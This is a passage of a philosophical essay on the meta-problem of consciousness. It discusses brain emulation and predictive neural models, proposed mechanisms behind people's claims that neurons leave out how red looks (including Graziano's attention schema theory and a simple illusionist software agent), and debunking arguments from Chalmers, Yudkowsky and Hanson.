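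People can sometimes make predictions from a connectome without simulating it. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, examined the connections of six types of neurons in the fly's visual system and predicted that they detect the orientation of edges. His prediction came with an explanation, because he worked it out from which neurons excite or inhibit which others. Such reasoning would be much harder if everything in a brain affected everything else. But the analysis in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that small, independent groups of neurons account best for activity in the fly's brain, and that stimulating one group has little effect outside it. Nobody has yet tested this by stimulating the groups across a whole brain.

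In early 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly by connecting a simulation of the fly's brain to a simulated body, which performed several behaviours. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says that the brain model drew on the work of Shiu and colleagues, whose earlier model had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure doesn't cover everything a fly does, and because the earlier model had no body, it couldn't be used to test whether the brain's signals would produce a normal walk.

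Two weeks later, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton connected a simulated fly's body to a network based on the connectome of a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons and no legs. With training, the worm's network learned to control the fly's body. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes this as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. Eon says that its brain model comes from real connections and not from training on behaviour, so its fly may not be like Brunton's. But we can't tell from a video of a fly walking which kind of model is controlling it.

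A talking emulation would raise the same doubt more strongly. Suppose the researchers copied the philosopher's brain but couldn't work out how its signals produce her speech, so they trained a language model to turn the signals into sentences. The system might say that a description of neurons leaves out how red looks. The researchers couldn't be sure that this came from her brain, because the language model would have been trained on the writing of many philosophers who say the same thing.

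### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a network that predicts how neurons respond to video in the mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes what the animal sees. The researchers trained a shared core on recordings from several mice, then adapted it to new mice using much less data. Although the core had learned only from natural videos, the model also predicted responses to noise patterns and still images. For each neuron, it could produce a list of numbers describing how the neuron responds, which the researchers call a functional barcode.

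A barcode helps researchers compare neurons but doesn't explain anything. The model was more informative when researchers combined it with a map of real connections. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that neurons which respond similarly to natural videos are more likely to connect, even when they are in different layers or areas. The researchers used the model to separate what each neuron responds to from where in the mouse's field of view it responds. After they allowed for how close together the cells' branches ran, only what the neurons respond to predicted which ones were connected. They could hardly have made this comparison from recordings alone, because a mouse can watch only a limited number of videos.

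Another group used predictive models to search for the images that would most excite individual neurons. According to *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), many of these neurons respond to a particular pattern in one part of their receptive field (the small part of the scene they respond to) and to many variations on a texture in the other. The researchers checked their findings by showing mice images chosen with the model. In a related analysis, they pasted 10,000 random pieces of natural images into one part of a neuron's receptive field, left the other part unchanged, and used the model to predict the neuron's response to each.

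Of these cases, this one best supports the view that prediction can lead to understanding. The model is too complicated for anyone to follow, but researchers used it to find a pattern in how the neurons behave that can be described in two sentences, and then confirmed it in animals. They had to decide what to search for, though, because the model's predictions alone would not have revealed the pattern.

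### Whether accuracy gets in the way

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is less optimistic. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), she compares neural networks with simpler models of the brain areas that control movement and process vision. The networks predict better, but scientists learn less from them about how the brain works. She thinks there is a real trade-off between prediction and understanding. A simple model that leaves out or distorts many details may help people understand more than an accurate one does.

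As BJPS Review of Books' *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted* explains, Chirimuuta argues in her later book that neuroscientists always work with a simplified brain, because they study small pieces of it away from their normal surroundings and from the animal's past. A perfect emulation of the philosopher would simplify nothing, so on this view researchers would still have most of their work to do.

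The trade-off seems real if we compare one model with another, but scientists can use more than one. The rule about expert recommendations was as accurate as Centaur on that experiment and far easier to understand, and researchers found it because they had both models. But the rule covers only one experiment, and Chirimuuta may well be right that no single model could be as broad as Centaur and as easy to understand as the rule.

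Another philosopher, Emily Sullivan, thinks that understanding is limited less by a model's complexity than by a lack of evidence connecting the model with the thing it models. A neural network that identifies skin cancer from photographs can help doctors understand the disease, because they already have good evidence that cancerous moles look different from harmless ones. She contrasts this with a network that supposedly identified people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Even if its guesses were good, nobody knew whether they depended on the shape of people's faces or on how they had dressed and posed.

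Sullivan's account fits these cases better than a simple contrast between accurate models and understandable ones. The mouse model is about as opaque as Centaur, but researchers tested what they learned from it by showing images to mice. There is much less evidence that anything inside Centaur resembles what happens inside a person. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity could predict brain scans better than Llama's. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that models without Centaur's special training could also closely match brain scans.

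Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defended network models in two papers published in 2024. They agree that a good model should describe a mechanism, but they don't think its parts must match the brain's neuron by neuron. Two people's brains don't match that closely either, so a reasonable standard is that a model should resemble a brain about as much as one brain resembles another. They also argue that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it well, so two systems that both do a very hard task are more likely to work in similar ways. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea for the simplest solutions to hard tasks.

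Yamins and others had found evidence for this in 2014. They trained networks to recognise objects, without using brain recordings, and the networks that recognised objects best also best predicted activity in a monkey's visual cortex. Cao and Yamins think we can understand such a network through the task and the constraints that shaped it, even if nobody can summarise its connections. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), however, argues that comparing models with several brain regions at once exposes the limits of this approach.

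If Cao and Yamins are right, a model that could predict everything the philosopher will ever say would probably resemble her quite closely, because the task is extremely hard. Predicting a single remark is much easier, since a tape recorder could play it. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that familiar experiments are also too easy, because models of very different sizes did about equally well on them but differed much more on new ones. Testing a model on her replies to unfamiliar arguments would therefore reveal more about whether it works like her than testing it on years of her usual conversation.

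### What this suggests about remarks on red

None of these models predicts what people say about their experience. Centaur's participants were choosing products or slot machines, and flies and mice can't speak. But researchers could study what people say about their experience in some of the same ways.

Researchers could start with a simple theory, such as that whenever people can't describe what they are aware of, they think neurons leave something out. They would then look for conversations that an accurate model of several people's speech predicted correctly and the theory did not. One might be about cacti like those in Chalmers's example, which people can't describe but don't find mysterious. If the model correctly predicted that people wouldn't find the cacti mysterious, the researchers would know the theory needed something more. Someone would still have to work out what to add, as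 Binz and colleagues did with the expert recommendations.

They could also copy the mouse researchers and use the emulation to search for questions that make the philosopher's remark much more or less likely. The emulation might predict that she never makes it when asked to compare two reds, but nearly always does when asked about one red by itself. They could check this by asking her. They would then know something about the remark that she may not have known, but they would still need to find out what in her brain makes the difference.

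The work on Centaur suggests a simple check to make first. A model could predict the philosopher's replies well just by learning that she often says neurons leave out the look of red. So the researchers should withhold everything she has previously said about consciousness, give the model only the tomato and a colleague's new argument, and see whether it can still predict her reply. If it can't, it has learned little about her beyond what her colleagues already know.

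## Whether any proposed mechanism produces the right words

Nobody has scanned the philosopher, so nobody knows which parts of her brain would matter. But people have been guessing for centuries what process leads someone to say that neurons leave out how red looks. Chalmers collected more than a dozen of these guesses and thinks that about half may be partly right. He imagines someone building a robot that perceives, acts and talks. The robot would need to keep track of its own states, and some sensible way of doing this might also lead it to make the same claim about red.

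He applies the same test to most of the promising proposals. People keep track of their beliefs as well as their experiences, yet hardly anyone is baffled by believing that Canberra is in Australia. A mechanism that works the same way for beliefs therefore can't fully explain why red seems so mysterious.

### Not seeing the machinery

The oldest idea is that people can't introspect their own neurons. In 1655 Thomas Hobbes complained that certain metaphysicians had noticed they could consider thinking without considering the body, and had concluded that thinking doesn't need a body. Chalmers calls this kind of explanation introspective opacity. In the illustrative account, for example, the philosopher's colour signal arrives without a record of how her visual system computed it, so she represents her state but doesn't represent it as physical. To produce her sentence, she must also go from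 "I don't notice any neurons in this" to "there are no neurons in this".

David Armstrong compared this step to a stage trick in which a cloth covers a woman's head and the audience, seeing no head, seems to see a headless woman. Chalmers objects that people usually don't make this mistake. If a tall man in a crowd blocks your view of someone's head, she doesn't look headless. You can have no idea how your computer works without thinking that part of it is non-physical. Your belief about Canberra doesn't seem non-physical either, even though you don't notice neurons when you reflect on it.

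So the missing record explains why she can't say how her neurons produce the look of red, but not why she thinks they don't account for it.

### Having no further reason

Suppose the robot says there is something green in front of it, and an engineer asks how it knows. It can answer that it is representing something green. If she asks how it knows *that*, it may have nothing to add, because its designers gave it no access to the processes that put it in that state. A robot built to look for reasons would then treat the fact that it is representing green as basic evidence that it knows directly.

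The philosopher may be in the same position. She treats "red looks like this" as something she knows directly. When a colleague tells her about neurons, she finds that facts about neurons were not among her reasons for believing that red looks like this, and she says that neurons don't explain why it does. She would be confusing her reasons for believing something with the reasons it is true, which is an easy mistake to make.

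Beliefs also pose a problem here, because a person can't say how she knows that she believes Canberra is in Australia. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that perception is special because we can also tell which sense is involved, such as sight or smell. Chalmers replies that we can likewise tell a belief from a desire, and he doesn't see why only the first kind of access should produce a deep mystery.

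He thinks a better answer is that people feel acquainted with their experiences in a way they don't with their beliefs. An experience seems directly present to us, and its whole nature seems to be revealed. The second impression would supply the step missing from Armstrong's account. If the philosopher assumes she can see everything there is to the look of red, and she sees no neurons, she can reasonably conclude that it involves none. The audience at the trick would reason similarly if they were sure that nothing could be hidden from them.

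But someone would still have to explain this impression without mentioning consciousness. Perhaps it has to do with what she can do next. She can turn a tomato round to see its back, so it is useful for her brain to represent the tomato as having more to it than she currently sees. She can't turn the look of red round to see its back. This is only a guess, and it would need to explain why we don't have the same impression about beliefs.

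### Simple qualities and simple relations

Another proposal starts with colours themselves. Two ripe tomatoes affect light in similar but very complicated ways. The visual system cannot work out the physics of their skins, but it can manage by giving both the same simple label. It might place each colour on three scales: red–green, blue–yellow and brightness. These scales have nothing to do with size, weight or position, so a colour won't seem to consist of anything physical. The philosopher Richard Hall calls colours of this kind "dummy properties", because the system can use the labels even if nothing in the world has the qualities they stand for.

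Derk Pereboom suggests that introspection treats mental states in much the same way. The philosopher's brain must track which of her states are alike, but it can't represent them as patterns of firing neurons, so it represents them as having simple qualities. When she says "this", she means one of those qualities. She compares it with what she has read about neurons, finds nothing in common, and says that a description of neurons leaves it out.

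This does better on Chalmers's test. Her brain can represent the belief that the cat is on the mat by its content, using its existing representations of things like cats and mats, so it doesn't need a new set of qualities for beliefs.

However, many philosophers say that if you attend to your experience of a leaf, the only green you find is the green of the leaf. If they are right, introspection doesn't add any qualities of its own. People also give up the idea that colours are simple qualities of objects much more readily than the idea that experiences have felt qualities. Pereboom's account treats the two ideas alike, so it needs something more to explain this difference.

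Chalmers suggests that introspection may simplify a relation instead. When the robot sees a red square, its relation to the square involves light, a lens, sensors and a lot of computation. Its model of itself doesn't need most of this, and could represent seeing as a simple link between itself and the square. The philosopher's visual system would then represent a simple red, and her self-model would represent a simple awareness of it. She would therefore say that a long explanation about billions of cells seems to be about something else.

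A brain could represent believing as a simple link just as easily. Chalmers's possible answers include that the functions of belief are easier to represent, and that deep puzzlement requires both a simple relation and a simple quality, while beliefs involve only the relation. He favours combining all these ideas, but admits that the result is in some ways closer to a detailed description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

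### Graziano's model of attention

The most developed theory of this kind is Graziano's attention schema theory, which proposes that people claim to be conscious because their brains contain a simplified model of attention. *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (Graziano, 2019) starts from the principle that a brain can't make a claim without containing the information the claim is based on. Information about an apple's colour is enough for a person looking at it to say that the apple is red, but not that she *experiences* red. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can correctly describe some features of things while reporting no experience of seeing them. Graziano concludes that a report of experience depends on some additional information, and he asks what that information is about.

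His answer is attention, meaning the process by which the brain strengthens some signals and weakens their competitors, so that the stronger ones have more influence on memory, speech and action. This is broader than the narrow focus the word means in everyday speech. People usually report being conscious of what they are attending to in this sense, even when they attend to several things at once.

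To control an arm, the brain keeps a rough description of its size, shape and position, which is why you can say where your arm is with your eyes closed. The description leaves out nearly all anatomical detail. Graziano thinks the brain controls attention with a similarly rough model, which he calls the attention schema.

To work out what this model would contain, he imagines starting with a textbook on attention and removing whatever the brain doesn't need for controlling attention. He first removes the neurons and synapses, then the pathways and the technical distinctions between kinds of attention. What remains describes something inside me that can take hold of an apple or a thought, makes it vivid, and enables me to react to it and remember it. The only physical detail in this description is a rough location, somewhere inside the body.

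On this account, the philosopher's visual system represents the tomato as red, and her attention schema represents her as having grasped that red with some inner power. When her colleague asks about it, her brain uses both models to produce an answer. Because neither model represents neurons, she speaks of something that neurons don't explain.

Kammerer sees the same gap in the attention schema theory as in Armstrong's account. If the schema leaves out the physical details, people should think of consciousness as something whose weight and hardness they don't yet know. Instead, many are sure it has neither. Graziano answers with the example of a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the tap includes its position and pressure but no information about taste, and taste seems irrelevant to the tap rather than a property you haven't identified yet. Graziano thinks physical properties seem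 irrelevant to consciousness in the same way.

Graziano's account gives good reason to expect people to say that consciousness weighs nothing. It explains their puzzlement less well, because nobody thinks there is a hard problem about why a tap on the shoulder has no flavour. Graziano could reply that people already know what taps are, whereas the attention schema is their only source of information about the inner power it describes.

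Graziano also uses his theory to explain why arguments don't make the puzzlement go away. A girl pretending to be a puppy can say "I'm a puppy", but her brain's model of her body, the sight of her hands, and her memory of eating breakfast with a spoon all contradict the claim. If someone could rewrite all of these, she would sincerely believe she was a puppy. You might persuade her otherwise by pointing out that puppies don't speak English, but she would still feel like one. According to Graziano, people who accept his theory are in her position, because learning the theory doesn't change the attention schema. The philosopher could therefore accept his theory and still want to say her sentence about red.

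Chalmers complains that Graziano says surprisingly little about why the model would make awareness seem non-physical, though the reply about the tap on the shoulder came after this complaint. Chalmers also doubts that attention is the right thing to model, since we seem to be conscious of many things we aren't attending to. He suggests that consciousness might be a model of representation in general. Graziano replies that people don't report experiencing everything their brains represent, and that their reports track attention much more closely.

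The belief test raises a more serious difficulty. The schema also covers attention to thoughts, such as Graziano's example of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4. If the schema alone made awareness mysterious, the philosopher should be as ready to say that neurons leave out what it is like to think about arithmetic as what it is like to see red. Some people do say this, but red is the usual example. The theory seems to explain the part of her sentence about being aware of something better than the part about *red*, and it may need Pereboom's simple qualities to explain the second part.

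Some evidence suggests that awareness and the control of attention are connected. Graziano (2021), in *Understanding consciousness*, describes experiments in which a very dim or brief stimulus draws people's attention even though they insist that nothing appeared. They then can't deliberately hold their attention on the stimulus, shift it strategically or suppress it. We would expect this if people need the attention schema both to report a stimulus and to control their attention to it. Graziano dislikes the word "illusionism" for his view because it suggests that there is nothing in our heads, and prefers to call the inner essence a useful caricature of something real.

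Experiments with artificial neural networks support the claim that such a model would be useful. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained a network to play a simple game of catch by moving a spotlight of attention to follow a ball. With a model of its own attention, the network learned the game. When they switched the model off, it played much worse, and networks that never had one learned poorly, even though their inputs contained enough information. In 2024 Farrell, Ziman and Graziano found that networks with an attention schema were better at judging what other networks were attending to, and that their own attention was easier for other networks to judge.

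None of these networks can talk, so the experiments don't show that an attention schema would lead anything to say that it has a non-physical inner power. To test that, researchers would need a network that could describe its own states and had learned language without training on human writing about consciousness.

### Byrnes's learned self-models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a related account in his eight-post series *Intuitive Self-Models*. He thinks the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. A baby who often sees cars learns to expect them on roads. But sometimes she thinks of a car when no road is in sight, and to predict that thought, her brain has to model what goes on in her own head. On this view, people learn their model of awareness much as they learn about cars, whereas Byrnes reads Graziano as thinking that evolution built it in specially.

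Byrnes proposes that the model represents awareness as a kind of container that can hold any thought, but only one at a time. This picture is fairly accurate, because the cortex can't fully process two unrelated thoughts at once. For example, you can't read an insurance policy while thinking about the meaning of life.

Byrnes has more to say about free will. In the series' third post, *The Active Self*, he compares a rock, the static on a television and a live mouse. After handling a rock for a while, you can predict what it will do. You can't predict each speck of static, but you soon stop caring. A mouse holds your attention and keeps surprising you. Byrnes thinks the brain learns to treat this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, which he calls "vitalistic force", just as people treat a joke as funny in itself.

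People's own minds also surprise them. When an attractive idea comes up, they start thinking about how to carry it out, but can't predict what plan they will come up with. So the brain's model includes an inner agent, the Active Self, which wants things and is inherently unpredictable. Someone who is told that every decision comes from a mechanism then has to imagine something both inherently unpredictable and clockwork, which Byrnes compares to imagining a square circle.

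This is a convincing explanation of why people resist the idea that their choices have mechanical causes. It identifies something the brain has reason to represent, explains how the representation goes wrong, and leads to a remark that people really make. But it doesn't apply to the tomato, which surprises no one. The philosopher knows exactly how red will look the next time she sees it, so her complaint isn't that neurons can't account for something unpredictable.

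A reader of the series similarly objected that Byrnes had explained why people say that thoughts come one after another in a single stream, but not why they say they are conscious. One can imagine people who have the same stream but never claim to be conscious. The reader thought the difficulty arises even for sight alone, since people claim to see a continuous picture with colour, depth and shape, not merely to have information about what is in front of them. The reader added that experienced meditators who lose the sense of having a self or free will often seem more impressed by consciousness, which suggests that consciousness needs a different explanation from the sense of self or free will.

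Byrnes replied that the visual cortex holds different information from other parts of the cortex and uses it differently, so it makes sense that the brain would model seeing as different from having a hunch. People who still ask whether this is "really" consciousness may be like someone who knows all of an object's properties and still wonders whether it is really a carrot. The reader answered that the difference between seeing something and vaguely sensing that it is there is more than a difference in labels. Byrnes's reply helps explain why people describe the two differently. It doesn't explain why they think neurons could account for a hunch but not for red, if they do think that.

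### A program that can't say what red is

These accounts describe in English what a brain might do, and a description can seem complete until someone tries to build what it describes. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) reports one such attempt. Luke Muehlhauser chose which mechanisms to try, and the programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote the code.

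The main idea came from Chalmers's 1990 paper. When light reaches the eye, three kinds of cone cell respond to different ranges of wavelengths, and later stages turn their responses into positions on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness scales. The information about wavelengths is lost before it reaches the brain's speech system, which has no access to the neurons either. The speech system can tell two patches apart, but if someone asks how they differ, it can only produce "that one's red, and that one's green". Chalmers thought this was why colour seems strange, and that shape seems less strange because the visual system preserves it much better.

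The program stores each colour it "experiences" as a number from 0 to 255. The numbers form a wheel, so that 255 is next to 0. It answers questions using a theorem prover, software that works out what follows from a set of statements. The theorem prover can access only the sizes of the differences between the stored numbers, not the numbers themselves.

Suppose the program has experienced colours 20, 30 and 150, where 20 is red. The first and second differ by 10, the second and third by 120, and the first and third by 126, going the short way round the wheel. If someone asks whether the first colour is more like the second or the third, the program correctly picks the second. If someone asks whether the first colour is 20, it outputs "I don't know". Adding 50 to every number would give 70, 80 and 200, which have the same differences. There are 512 sets of numbers that fit these differences,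 because one can turn the wheel to any of 256 positions and also flip it over.

For the same reason, the program derives that inverted spectra are possible, as with the inverted twin whose red is the philosopher's green. It includes the assumption that other agents find the same differences between colours that it does. When asked whether any two agents must have the same experience of a given hue, it outputs that they might or might not. Nobody wrote that answer into the program. The theorem prover derives it because the differences alone can't rule out a rotated or flipped colour wheel.

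Shlegeris also gave the program a version of Kammerer's idea that being deceived by an appearance includes having an experience. The program therefore infers that an agent can be mistaken about the world but not about its own experiences.

Muehlhauser doesn't think the program is a convincing answer to people who find illusionism too sketchy, or that it is close to being something whose interests matter morally. Before starting, he guessed that trying to program a mechanism would reveal something interesting about 20 per cent of the time, such as a hidden contradiction or a simpler way to get the same result. He lowered that estimate after trying a few. Much of the code existed only to make the theorem prover work. He thought that explaining even ten mechanisms would take so many words that hardly anyone would read them, and he decided not to continue.

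Shlegeris found that the logic he was using couldn't express some of the thoughts he wanted. It couldn't represent that two agents could question each other forever without finding out whether their colours matched. It also couldn't represent Armstrong's step from not perceiving something to perceiving its absence, or believing something until someone argues you out of it. He thinks most people casually assume that everyone sees colours as they do, until they hear about inverted spectra and realise that nothing they know rules them out.

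Chalmers knew of no other computational work of this kind when he wrote about the meta-problem. He pointed out that the program reproduces some of what people say about experience but is so simple that few would call it conscious. He therefore advised caution about using such talk to test whether a machine is conscious.

Soares's standard would also require the program to produce its answers for the same reasons we do, which is harder to judge. It may do so in one respect. The philosopher can only tell a colleague what red looks like by comparing it with other colours, and this may well be because the parts of her brain that produce speech, like the program, have only comparisons to work with. The program also suggests why beliefs seem different from experiences, since "Canberra is in Australia" tells any English speaker exactly what she believes.

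But the same limits occur in cases that nobody finds mysterious. Many people can tell how far apart two musical notes are but can't name either of them. They might not notice if every note in a tune were moved up by the same amount. They know this, but they don't conclude that physics leaves out pitch. Similarly, someone who drew a map of a country knowing only the distances between its cities couldn't tell which way was north or whether the map was a mirror image of the real one, and would look for a compass to find out.

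The philosopher thinks she already has the look of red and that the neuroscientists don't. She doesn't regard it as a missing number that someone could read off with the right instrument. The program's reasoner, by contrast, lacks a number that its programmers have. It also has no concept of neurons or of what would count as an explanation, so it can't judge that an explanation has failed. It reproduces two thoughts that philosophers often use when arguing for the hard problem, but it doesn't output a problem report.

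### People who see no problem

Almost anyone who can see colours and keep track of their own states should have all these mechanisms. If any of them were enough to produce problem reports, nearly everyone should feel somewhat inclined to say what the philosopher says.

Chalmers assumed that the inclination, or at least its basis, is widely shared, but said he would be delighted if someone tested this. Rodrigo Díaz did so in *Do People Think Consciousness Poses a Hard Problem?* (2021) and concluded that problem intuitions are not widespread. Justin Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir had argued in 2019 that most people don't even have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness. Sytsma and Edouard Machery had already found in 2010 that ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. If people thought of both as experiences, one might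 expect them to treat the two alike. Chalmers replied that "see" can mean just detecting something and reacting to it, while "pain" more naturally suggests a feeling.

People's answers also depend on the case. Iris Berent argued in *Consciousness isn't "hard"* (2024) that in some scenarios people treat conscious experience as physical and as showing up in the brain, and that psychological biases help produce the intuition that it isn't physical. Professional philosophers are more inclined to see a problem. In a 2020 survey, about 62 per cent accepted that there is a hard problem and about 30 per cent denied it.

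This is awkward for anyone who thinks a universal mechanism is enough. People who deny the problem may feel its pull but have decided to resist it, as a physicalist philosopher might, though that seems less likely for people who have never thought about the matter. Alternatively, the mechanism's effect may depend on something that varies between people, such as religion, language or having read Descartes. Chalmers thinks such influences probably matter but that something more universal underlies them. He predicts that people will agree more readily that the scientist in the black-and-white room would learn something than that zombies are conceivable.

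Shlegeris's remark about inverted spectra suggests a third explanation, that people may have the right mechanism but make no problem report until someone asks the right question. The program doesn't bring up inverted spectra unprompted, but it gives the same answer whenever someone asks about them. A survey asking only whether science can explain consciousness might miss people like this. But researchers who explained the thought experiment first might teach people the intuition the survey was meant to measure.

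They could partly avoid this by giving everyone the same explanation in terms of neurons and comparing their answers about different qualities. If Chalmers was right in 1990 that colour seems strange because the brain recodes it so heavily, people should be more willing to say that the explanation leaves out how red looks than that it leaves out how a square looks. If they found both equally puzzling, or neither puzzling, that would count against his account. The comparison would also show whether people who see no problem about red treat it just as they treat a square or feel a weaker version of the same difference.

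## Whether explaining the speech without experience undermines belief in experience

Suppose the research succeeds, and the philosopher reads a complete account of how her brain produces the sentence "Nothing about my neurons tells you why red looks like this". She understands every step, and the account never refers to experience. Should she be less sure that she experiences red?

People often lose confidence in a belief when they learn where it came from. If a man is sure that his train leaves at 9:14 and then remembers that he only dreamed it, he no longer has a reason to believe it. The train may still leave at 9:14, but his dream had nothing to do with the timetable. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument.

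Chalmers compares the philosopher's situation with debates about belief in gods and moral belief. Atheists can explain belief in gods without any gods, and some conclude that the belief is unjustified. Richard Joyce argued in 2006 that people hold moral beliefs because of evolutionary pressures, and that these beliefs are unjustified too. In the same year, Sharon Street used evolution to argue against the view that there are objective moral truths. She argued that if that view were true, our moral beliefs would be unreliable.

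### The debunking argument

Chalmers rejects the corresponding argument about consciousness, but he states it as follows:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they have such an explanation, they are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

He mentions an older, related argument. In 1975 Sydney Shoemaker defended functionalism by arguing that if beings could share our beliefs and the way our minds work but lack consciousness, we couldn't know that we were conscious.

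The conclusion is compatible with people being conscious. In *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism*, Maung (2023) imagines a thirsty person in a desert who comes to believe, through wishful thinking, that there is water ahead. There might still be water. Maung says that illusionists commit a genetic fallacy, treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false, when they explain why we judge that we have experience and conclude from this that we don't. Maung is right about the logic, but the thirsty person would still be unwise to keep walking because of that belief alone.

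Chalmers thinks a realist can block the argument in any of three ways. One relies on his claim that the experience of red is part of the philosopher's belief about it. If so, a topic-neutral explanation covers only the judgment that a zombie could share, which doesn't include the experience, and the first premise is false of the belief itself.

Someone could also reject the second premise by denying that a belief needs to be caused by what it is about. Chalmers holds that we are acquainted with our experiences, meaning that we are directly aware of them rather than inferring that they exist. He thinks this acquaintance justifies the philosopher's belief that she experiences red. If so, discovering what caused the belief would undermine that justification only if it cast doubt on the acquaintance.

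In his remaining reply, Chalmers distinguishes two meanings of "independent". An explanation might not mention experience, or it might describe a process that could have happened without experience. Neither is enough to debunk a belief. A physicist could explain your belief in a table without mentioning the table, and the same brain activity could occur without one, but the belief is still justified if a table in fact caused it. Chalmers thinks the second premise is plausible only if experience plays no causal part in the process, doesn't make up any of it, and isn't made up of it. The researchers' account doesn't establish this, because an account can leave out experience even when experience is involved in the process.

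This last reply seems the strongest because it doesn't need a special theory of belief or acquaintance. But correlationists, who hold that experience accompanies brain activity without affecting it, can't say that experience helped cause the belief, so they must rely on the other two replies.

### The coincidence argument

Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains even if these replies succeed, and he turns it into another argument:

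1. Our intuitions about consciousness have an explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If they do, and they are correct, then they are correct by coincidence.
3. They are not correct by coincidence.
4. So they are not correct.

A zombie would have these intuitions too, since they are only dispositions to judge and say certain things. Saying that experience is part of the philosopher's belief therefore doesn't help. Appealing to acquaintance doesn't help either, because the argument isn't about what entitles her to her belief. Even if she is fully entitled to believe that she experiences red, it could still be puzzling that her brain produces words that fit the experience, since it would have produced the same words with or without the experience.

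A realist can still ask what "independent" means, but the answer is less satisfying than it was for tables. Once we know that a table caused someone's belief in it, nobody finds the match strange. In the philosopher's case, the way her brain processes are organised seems to explain almost everything about her intuitions, and Chalmers says it is easy to see experience as "a fortunate and optional extra". Correlationists can appeal to the laws connecting brain states with experience, but under other laws she might have been a zombie, or felt pleasure whenever she now feels pain, and would still have said the same things.

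Evolution can't easily explain why what we say about experience would match the experience itself. As Dynomight points out, if consciousness does nothing, it can't affect natural selection, including any selection for saying that we have it. Natural selection might favour brains that talk about an inner life if such talk is useful, but not because it is true.

Someone could accept the luck and reject the third premise. Chalmers notes that any belief that depends on laws of nature may involve some luck. Still, he thinks realists need to say more, and he prefers theories that connect experience as closely as possible with the causes of our reports.

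### Yudkowsky's miracle

In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky (2008) makes a blunter version of the argument. He thinks zombies seem possible at first because people picture consciousness as a passive listener that hears their thoughts. If the listener only listens, we can imagine removing it without changing anything else. But when a person notices her own awareness and says aloud, "I am aware that I am aware," the listener seems to have affected her lips.

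He compares this to a black box left by visiting aliens. You poke it, ask it questions and try to make it produce gold, and you conclude that it has no effects. But you can see the box and thank the aliens for it, so it must have had some effect on you. The aliens also left a second box in your living room that really has no effects, so you don't know it is there.

Yudkowsky argues against the view Chalmers defended in 1996, on which physics explains everything Chalmers writes and experience has no influence on his writing. Yudkowsky calls the physical system that does the writing the "outer Chalmers". It would write the same books in a zombie world, where their claims about experience would be false. He concludes that the outer Chalmers must be reasoning badly, since nothing in its reasoning depends on whether anyone has experiences. Its conclusions are still true in our world, which he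 calls "a separate and additional miracle".

He then uses the rule that several claims can't be more likely to all be true than any one of them is. On the position he attacks, matter has non-physical properties of experience, philosophers talk about these properties for a separate physical reason, and the laws connecting the two happen to make this talk true. If, for illustration, the last claim had a 1 in 100 chance of being true given the other two, the whole theory would be a hundred times less probable than those two together. Yudkowsky thinks two rival theories need fewer miracles. One is Descartes's, in which the soul at least causes the talk about it. The other, which he prefers, is that consciousness happens within physics in a way nobody yet understands.

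Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why anyone would believe in a special property of experience and then add that it does nothing. A commenter on *Zombies Redacted*, a later version of the post, suggested that philosophers say the property does nothing because interactionism conflicts with the laws of physics. This is a fair explanation of why a careful person might accept the odd theory, but it doesn't make the match between talk and experience any less odd.

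The 1 in 100 figure is also hard to replace with a real estimate. If the laws linking brains to experience were a long list of unrelated pairings, it would be extremely lucky for them all to fit what people say. A single simple law might make most of what people say about experience true, but nobody knows how many equally simple laws would have made it false. In any case, Yudkowsky believes people are conscious. His argument supports including experience among the causes of speech, and someone can accept it without becoming an illusionist.

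### The same words either way

The economist Robin Hanson draws a different lesson in *Feels Data Is In*, a blog post he wrote after discussing with Bryan Caplan whether brain emulations would feel anything. Hanson thinks we already have nearly all the evidence we will ever get, though many people would rather wait for more. He argues that signals passing between brain cells seem to explain why people say, believe and remember that they feel, and that we would receive the same signals if they felt nothing. He applies this argument to other people, our past selves, and even what one half of a brain can know about the other.

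We can work this out with odds. Odds of 9 to 1 mean that something is nine times as likely to be true as false. When new evidence arrives, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

The number in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose the philosopher phones a colleague and says there is a tomato on her desk. The chance that she would say so is 90 per cent if there is one and 1 per cent if there isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 90. If the colleague's odds on a tomato were 1 to 10 before the call, they are now 90 to 10, or 9 to 1.

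Suppose the model gave the sentence about red a probability of 0.7. If her brain would have done the same things without experience, the sentence would also have a probability of 0.7 without experience, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 1. Two colleagues who gave odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 that she has experiences should keep those odds after hearing the sentence. A thousand more remarks about red wouldn't help them agree, because each would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

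If her remarks are equally likely with or without experience, they are not evidence either way, so debunking them only removes the support they seemed to give. Suppose another colleague started at even odds that she had experiences, and assumed that her remarks were twenty times as likely if she did. He would have reached odds of 20 to 1. When he learns that the remarks are equally likely either way, he should go back to even odds, but the discovery gives him no reason to go lower. An illusionist who wants him to go lower needs a further argument, such as that a theory without experience is simpler.

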